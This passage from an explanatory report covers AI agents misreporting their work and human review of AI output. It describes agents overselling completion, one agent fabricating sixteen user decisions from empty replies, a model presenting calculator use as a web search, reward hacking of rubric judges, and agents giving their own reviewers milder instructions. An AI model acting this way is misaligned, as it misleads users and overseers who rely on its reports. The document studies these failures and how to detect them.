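| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Most of the checking went into the severe cases, so the 1.8% figure is probably more reliable than the 34.7% figure. The judge also counts a session if a single claim fails, even a claim about a side issue that the agent later corrects. In one borderline case, an agent added a link to a website's menu, published the code and listed the link under "Verified working", but it never saw the page, which was behind a login. The user could check for the link by glancing at the menu.

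The judge may also have missed some omissions. Transluce found omissions harder to detect than false statements because the judge has to search the whole session for something that isn't there.

A severe case had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as an untested change going live or a report that concealed lost data. At 1.8%, about 86 of the public sessions qualified. (The study also measured how often agents weakened the review of their work, with a similar rate of severe cases.)

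### Sixteen empty replies

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user as part of a planning process and record the answers in a file. Other agents would then treat those answers as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen calls returned "User has answered your questions:" followed by nothing.

After each empty reply, the agent stated in its reasoning that the user had made a particular choice, such as "Auto-merge when possible". It wrote these choices into the decisions file, saved the file to the project and presented a summary of a dozen product decisions. The user replied that they were confused about why nobody had asked them any questions. The agent then admitted that it had been "effectively making up all the decisions myself".

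The damage was small because the user noticed and the file was withdrawn before it reached the main version of the project. Transluce still classed the case as severe, since the agent had fabricated a record of consent for others to rely on. A user who trusted the process and skipped the summary might have discovered this only after other agents had built the wrong product.

### Why the models cannot be ranked

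Transluce also reports overselling rates by model in the public sessions. They range from 62.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 17.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, and appear to fall steadily as models get stronger.

But each model worked for different people on different jobs, and nobody assigned the jobs at random. A developer may give a small model quick tasks with no tests, where the agent has little to base a claim on, or save the newest model for the hardest work. The session counts are also very uneven, with 3,741 for Opus 4.6 and only 46 for Opus 4.7. Eight of those 46 involved overselling, but even if the 46 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 31%. A fair ranking would require running every model on the same tasks, which Transluce recommends for future work.

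The same caution applies to the gap between the two sets of sessions, because Transluce's staff may supervise agents more closely than the public developers do, or give them different work.

### A calculator presented as a search

Chat assistants also misreport what they have done. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes what the company calls calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator and presented the action as a search. For example, if a user asks what 17 nights at €84 would cost, the model enters the multiplication into the browser tool and responds as though it had looked something up. The answer, €1,428, is correct, but the user may trust it more because it seems to come from a source.

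OpenAI classes this as reward hacking. In an earlier post, from December 2025, its researchers traced the behavior to a training error that had rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Training treated browser use as a proxy for looking things up, so doing sums in the browser also earned the reward.

The company studied the habit by replaying real conversations. It took chats from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, removed identifying details and the old model's last reply, and had a new model write that reply. A grader model then read the new replies and the reasoning behind them. In a retrospective test, an automated audit of such replays would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release.

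*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the rates per 100,000 replies that the graders found in real traffic for two later models.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Claims to have completed a task or answered a question without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 |
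| Misstates a tool's output or invents results from a tool | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| States as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 322.3 |

GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have completed its task in about one reply in 390. At that rate, under 3% of conversations with ten independent replies would include such a claim, far below Transluce's figure of 34.7% of coding sessions. The two figures come from different judges using different definitions. An agent that has used a tool 59 times also has much more to misreport than an assistant that has answered one question.

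The replays predicted some of these rates much better than others. For false claims of completion, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 281, close to the actual 259. For calculator hacking, the forecast was 1.7, about a twentieth of the actual 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the replay system and the live product. A company relying on this forecast would have thought calculator hacking had almost disappeared when it had tripled.

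### Reports, slides and literature reviews

Coding work at least leaves a record of commands and test results. A finished slide deck or report usually doesn't show how the agent made it, and the person who receives it may never see the session.

For example, an agent might introduce a literature review by saying that it searched four databases and read 60 papers, when the log shows one search and 12 abstracts. Even if every reference were genuine and passed the citation checks described earlier, the reader would overestimate how likely the review is to have caught a contrary result. An agent might also write "all formulas checked" in a spreadsheet without having checked them. Even if the formulas happened to be right, the claim could cause harm later by leading a colleague to decide that no further check is needed.

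There are few figures on how often models overstate their success in office work. SWE-chat contains only coding sessions, and OpenAI's sample left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, which include much professional work. Greenblatt found that models oversell their results more often on tasks that a program can't easily check. This suggests that the coding figures could understate the problem in office work, but he did not measure how often it happens there.

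In his experience, having a second model review the work helps, but agents' write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer too. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Agents that set up their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a milder review. Runs that cheated could also look better to a reviewer than runs that had accomplished more.

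### How a written rubric can be gamed

The rubrics for training models on such work give each criterion a weight, and a judge model decides which criteria an answer meets. In the simplest case,

score = total weight of the criteria the judge credits / total weight of all criteria

Suppose the rubric for the invoice report gives 2 points for stating how many invoices match, 5 for listing each discrepancy with its amount and cause, and 3 for proposing next steps. A report that gives the amounts but not the causes should fail the second criterion and score 0.5. If a lenient judge credits it anyway, the score is 1. Training then reinforces reports that leave out the causes, which are the hardest part to find.

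*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers features that raise the judge's score without improving the answer, such as length, flattery and "self-certification", meaning assurances in the answer about its own quality. Reward hacking occurs when training raises this term. "All 40 invoices reconciled" is self-certification, so a judge biased toward it would directly reward overselling.

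In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's apparent progress comes from the judge's mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the judge had newly credited. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers, and they counted a new credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

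| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge's errors seemed tolerable. When grading the untrained model's medical answers, it agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and wrongly credited only about 10%. Training made its errors matter more, as with the flawed reward models described earlier. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

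Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit, grouping them by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, as with the missing causes. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the causes occurred in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

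A stronger judge also doesn't make up for a bad rubric. With the stronger judge, models grading with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but models grading without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers improved mostly in completeness, because most of the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and they got worse in factual correctness, relevance and conciseness. Answers that met more of these criteria also tended to be longer and make more claims, though this is only a correlation. An office that marks its reports with a checklist could likewise get long reports that cover every heading but are less accurate.

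### Making rubrics harder to game

A panel of three leading models is expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the trained model. They had it write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much its probability for those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This drop shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the drop stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. The judge's own scores kept rising almost to the end, so a developer who watched only those would have trained for too long.

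*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead changes the training by removing a random part of the rubric from the reward at each step, so the model can't depend on always receiving credit for the same misjudged criterion. In tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. Scores from a stronger judge rose by up to 3% on a hard version of HealthBench and up to 7% on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, and the training judge gave less undeserved credit.

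These gains are modest, and hiding half the criteria can't make up for criteria the rubric lacks. For example, if no criterion covers whether the figures are correct, the work still won't be graded on accuracy.

### Telling a mistake from a claim with no basis

When an agent's report turns out to be false, the user may want to know whether the agent misread something or made the report up. The test in Transluce's rubric is whether the agent had anything to be mistaken about. The table applies this test to the report "All 40 invoices reconciled".

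| What the session record contains | How to read the report |
|---|---|
| The program processed 31 files and ended with "finished, no errors" | A mistake about a real signal |
| The program listed nine files that it could not open | A contradiction of output the agent had received |
| The agent ran no comparison at all | A claim with no basis |

An honest mistake can still count as overselling, because it also misleads the accountant, but the judge does not mark it as severe for being flagrant. A claim with no basis can be severe even if nothing in the record shows that the agent knew it was false. In the case of the sixteen replies, the claim had no basis, because the agent could not have misread an empty message as sixteen different choices.

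This test considers only evidence, which is sensible because intent is hard to establish. OpenAI's category for statements that contradict the model's own reasoning comes closer to identifying lies, but it works only if the model writes that reasoning down. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, leave out key steps or learn to obscure their intentions.

Asking the agent afterwards doesn't settle the matter either. Greenblatt found that when he asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the model typically admitted at once that it hadn't. The agent evidently had access to the information, but it may not have checked until he asked. The tests of sycophancy also showed that models tend to give in to accusations, including false ones. An admission is therefore convincing only if the record supports it, as it did for the invented decisions.

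Work that passes through several agents is harder still to judge, because one agent may write a misleading summary and another may repeat it without detecting the problem. Greenblatt saw models get a key fact wrong on very hard tasks, apparently because another model's output had misled them.

### Training models to disclose shortcuts

If models often admit the truth when asked, developers can try to make the admission routine. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). They asked GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a "confession", a second text on how far it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty and kept that reward separate from the reward for the answer.

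If admitting that nine invoices are missing lowered the score for the report, the agent would have a reason to hide that they are missing. With separate rewards for the report and the admission, the agent loses nothing by telling the truth, even if the false report has already earned full marks.

The researchers tested the model in situations designed to provoke misconduct, including invented facts and reward hacking. On average, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in 10% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in nearly half of those. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, which fits Greenblatt's experience that models without this training often admit to incomplete work when asked.

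In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Turpin, Arditi and colleagues tried to train a model to disclose reward hacking in its reasoning. They first trained it on examples that acknowledged the influence of a hint in the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for following hints to wrong answers. Afterwards, 6% of its responses exploited a hint without saying so, compared with 88% for a model trained without the first step.

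The model still took the shortcuts, but it acknowledged the influence of hints 94% of the time. In an office, a model that behaved this way would leave the nine invoices unmatched but tell the accountant that the work was incomplete. The experiment planted hints in questions with known answers, so it is weaker evidence about how accurately an agent would report a day's work.

Both methods also depend on the model recognizing what it did. An agent that misread "finished, no errors" can't confess to a mistake it didn't detect. Grading confessions for honesty also introduces another proxy. A judge that rewarded every admission would teach the model to confess to faults it didn't have, and users would soon stop reading the confessions.

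## What human checking catches and what it misses

A careful reviewer can remove most of the errors in a document and still leave a real risk. Take a legal memo with 20 citations, each with a 2% chance of being invented. The chance that the memo contains at least one invention is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^20 ≈ 33%

If a reviewer catches 90% of invented citations, the chance that any one citation is invented and missed falls to 0.2%, and the chance that the memo contains at least one such citation falls to about 4%. An office that files 100 memos like this a year should still expect about four to contain an invented citation.

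These figures assume that errors are independent, so inventing one citation doesn't make a model more likely to invent another, and missing one invention doesn't make a reviewer more likely to miss another. Real errors tend to cluster. A model may invent half its citations in an obscure area of law and none in a familiar one. The average is still 0.4 inventions per memo, but fewer memos contain any, and those that do contain more. This helps the reviewer, because finding one invention is a good reason to look up all the other citations.

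A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers have the same blind spots. One who also catches 90% of errors, independently of the first, lowers the memo's risk from 4% to 0.4%. But if both trust any citation with a plausible court and year, the second may miss everything the first missed, leaving the risk at 4%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) gives a reason to expect some overlap. People judge rare events poorly, and typically miss a larger share of them the rarer they are (the prevalence effect). Reviewers who see the same mix of cases develop the same bias, so their errors don't cancel out.

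The prevalence effect also reduces the benefit of a better model. If the rate of invented citations falls from 2% to 0.2%, reviewers may grow used to finding nothing and catch only 50% of them instead of 90%. The rate after checking would then fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, so a tenfold reduction in the model's invented citations would only halve the number left in the finished memo.

### When checking is worth the time

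Using a model saves time overall if

time saved > checking time + expected cost of missed errors

Say the memo takes five hours by hand and one hour with a model, which saves four. Looking up 20 citations at six minutes each takes two hours. On average 0.04 inventions per memo get past the reviewer, and if each one costs the firm 40 hours in hearings and corrected filings, the expected cost is 1.6 hours. The firm comes out 24 minutes ahead. If a missed invention cost more than 50 hours, it would do better to write the memo by hand. Skipping the check would be far worse, because 0.4 inventions per memo would cost 16 hours. (Lawyers have little choice about checking court filings. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that the State Bar of California has proposed an explicit duty to verify that cited authorities exist.)

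The last term should include only errors beyond those people make without a model. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial, law students who used the retrieval tool Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI.

### How each failure looks to a checker

A reviewer can catch an invented citation by looking it up, but has to read a real one to know whether it supports the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models used as checkers sometimes accept a citation to the right case but the wrong page. It also cites a count that found invalid citations in 604 of 56,381 papers (about 1%) at major AI and security venues, so reviewers don't always do even the easy check.

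Bias is visible only across many cases. With the two-point gap and eight-point spread from the section on hiring, a standard statistical comparison needs about 250 scores per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A person who reads files one at a time will miss it, however carefully they read, and may adopt the bias themselves, like the recruiters who followed biased recommendations.

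Reward hacking produces work that passes the check someone set, so the reviewer needs a different check. Rerunning the courier company's three tests would only confirm that the work passes them.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback makes work look correct to human judges, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people overlook. These errors may also differ from human ones, so years of correcting junior colleagues may not help much in spotting them. The paper predicts this for AI-written research and doesn't measure it, but the argument gives reviewers a reason not to rely on how good the work looks.

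### Doctors who received wrong advice

People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers call this automation bias and usually measure it by planting errors in the machine's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in summer 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

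Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That gap is averaged over six cases, only three of which had altered advice. If the unaltered cases made no difference, the gap on the altered ones was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below its unaided level.

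Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct normally | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
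|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Less experienced people can also gain the most from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased output removed much of the gain. Giving the tool to a hospital's junior staff may therefore bring the largest benefit but also the largest risk.

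Trials with planted errors measure how people respond to a wrong suggestion, but the harm a tool does in use also depends on how often it is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which a specialised image model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists were less accurate with the model's help in 32 observations, 12 of which met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong suggestion. Their accuracy improved more often than it fell.

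### Explanations, citations and time pressure

A written explanation gives a reviewer something to check, but it can also be persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five or a step-by-step argument.

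The radiologists who saw GPT-4's argument did best, 12.2 percentage points above those who worked alone. When GPT-4 was wrong, they followed it 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Those who saw the ranked list followed its wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. The list seems to have made the wrong answer more convincing, even though it may look cautious.

However, GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, against 75% for the single diagnosis). When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. Some of its benefit probably came from better answers rather than better checking.

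Links to sources also help people correct some errors and lead them into others. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer 16 dermatology questions each, then showed them a model's answer to each question with its sources. The doctors judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

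Doctors who had the right answer were much more likely to abandon it when a source seemed to support the model's wrong one. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so harder questions may account for some of the difference. Still, most guidance recommends opening and reading the source, and doing so did not reliably protect these doctors from the model's errors.

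In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. They dropped a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The share of wrong suggestions they accepted must be higher, because the 560 assessments include those with good advice. The experts dropped correct judgements about as often with a time limit as without one, but their final estimates were further from the truth with the limit.

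### Consultants and lawyers

Polished work can hide a wrong answer from both the person who signs it and the person who receives it. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with or without GPT-4 in 2023. On a set of 18 tasks within the model's abilities, those who used it completed 12.2% more, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. The researchers instead gave about half the consultants a business problem chosen because it was beyond the model's abilities.

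| Consultants' help on the hard problem | Correct | Rated coherence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

A manager who ranked the three groups by how coherent their work was would have put them in exactly the wrong order. According to the BCG Henderson Institute, even consultants warned that GPT-4 could give wrong answers did not challenge its output. Current models would probably solve this problem, but they have limits of their own, and the consultants couldn't tell where GPT-4's limits were.

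Some of the consultants did question the model. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes an analysis of 4,339 prompts from 72 of the firm's staff. When they asked for justification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 often apologised and added figures and reassurance but kept its original recommendation. The sycophancy tests found the opposite fault, with models dropping correct answers under pressure. In both cases the model's reply is a poor guide to whether its first answer was right, so the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat is sensible.

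The controlled studies of legal work have mostly used students. One trial compared Vincent AI with OpenAI's o1-preview by having 127 students complete six assignments under different conditions. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports 3 hallucinations in the work done with Vincent and 11 in the work done with o1-preview. But o1-preview improved quality more, by about 10% to 28% on four of the assignments, compared with 8% to 15% for Vincent. A firm that can check citations cheaply might reasonably prefer o1-preview despite its additional hallucinations.

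Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial in which about 100 law students used AI to revise their own memos. The revisions often improved weak drafts but made some strong ones worse. In those cases, the student was a better judge than the AI but accepted its changes anyway.

### Programmers and the review queue

The best evidence on programmers comes from company records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews) rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month per active developer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes.

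This is the best evidence so far that a company can use far more machine-written code without an obvious fall in quality. It doesn't prove that quality held up, because counting changes that were later undone misses defects nobody has found and code that will be hard to maintain. AI also may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues estimate that it multiplied output by 1.5 to 2.09.

Code review changed much more than measured quality did. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but its reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Because the total had also tripled, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

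Human review has also declined at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations on the hosting site GitHub. People usually reviewed changes with traces of AI use less often than other changes, and the median gap was 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for other changes.

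*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 developers. Only 25% said they read every line of AI-written code before running it, while 73% said they ran it and looked at the output. All but one had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Developers also accept subtle bugs from colleagues, so without a comparison this doesn't show that AI-written code is worse.

### When the model is right and the reviewer is wrong

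A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting correct work. In the dermatology study, when doctors started with a wrong answer and the model was right, their final answer was still wrong in 36% of cases.

Even an expert's answer key can be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Each corrected solution matched the model's answer.

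*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited six older sets of physics problems and traced 63% of the apparent model errors it examined to faults in the tests. For work at this level, a disagreement between model and expert is a reason to recheck both answers, because an expert who overrules the model without rechecking will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. However, these problems were calculations with a single correct result, which legal arguments and business plans seldom have.

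### Four ways to organise the checks

Reviewers can check everything, check a random sample, check what a second model flags, or have the model that wrote the text link each claim to a source to make checking faster. The table compares these methods for 1,000 citations, of which 20 are invented. It assumes that a reviewer needs six minutes per citation, or two with a link, and catches 90% of the invented citations they check. The second model flags 84% of the invented citations and 5% of the genuine ones.

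| Method | Checked by hand | Hours | Inventions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every citation | 1,000 | 100 | 2 |
| Every citation, with links | 1,000 | 33 | 2 |
| Random tenth | 100 | 10 | 18 |
| Flagged citations only | 66 | 7 | 5 |
| Flagged, plus a random tenth of the rest | 159 | 16 | 5 |

The second row is probably too favorable, because the dermatology study suggests that people catch fewer errors when a source seems to support the answer. Checking a random sample removes few errors, but it is the only way to estimate how many there are without much work. If the office checked a random sample as well as the flagged citations, it could estimate how many errors the second model misses.

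The 84% comes from Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, who planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of them but needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 55.0%, which implies that only about 41% of its alarms were real. In ordinary filings, where errors are rarer, the share would be lower still, and a reviewer who gets mostly false alarms may start to ignore them. (Lookup tools and other automatic detectors, described earlier, cost less but catch fewer kinds of error.)

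Reviewing only the cases a second model flags is risky when that model misses some kinds of error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food-aid payments. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review raised that number to 25. Even when the AI flagged every detectable error, the combination brought 27 jurisdictions to their target, compared with 21 when only flagged cases were reviewed.

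A second opinion can also direct the reviewer's attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three models of other families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1 to 14 points. The trial tested both cues together, so the traffic light may not account for the whole gain.

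Another option is to hide the output when the model's confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this limits the harm from automation bias but increases false negatives, so people miss more of what they were looking for. It also requires a reliable way to estimate when the model is likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, or about a quarter fewer. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed this difference.

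### Utah's staged review of prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample.

The amount of evidence from the first stages depends on how rare the errors are. The table assumes one prescription per patient and a physician who notices every error.

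| True rate of serious errors | Chance of seeing none in 100 patients | Chance of seeing none in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

The first 100 patients would almost certainly expose a bad system, but a system that harms 1 patient in 100 has a better than one in three chance of finishing them with no recorded errors. If the physician noticed only two thirds of the errors, that chance would rise to 51%. A physician who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row is in much the same position as the radiologists after their ten correct suggestions.

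From the 101st patient on, physician review comes too late to prevent the initial harm from a wrong prescription. At an error rate of 1%, about four of the next 400 patients would receive one before a physician read the file. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, which a patient can stop using, but would not be for a blood thinner.

The weekly sample mainly detects changes. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week and a physician read 50, an error rate of 1% would mean ten errors a week, and the sample would include at least one in about 39% of weeks. Over four weeks the chance of including at least one rises to 87%, but about 95% of the errors would go unread. The early results apply only to the version that produced them, so a new model would be a good reason to go back to the first stage.

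Utah had already allowed another company, Doctronic, to renew existing prescriptions with AI. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the program covers 192 drugs. A total of 250 checks would average fewer than two per drug. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a more demanding rule, under which physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%.

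Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own, though the state has started an independent review. Two physicians might also have disagreed with each other on some of the other 9%. But at that rate, almost every run of 100 reviews would include some disagreement, so a scheme that relaxes checks in stages needs a limit on disagreement as well as a required number of patients.
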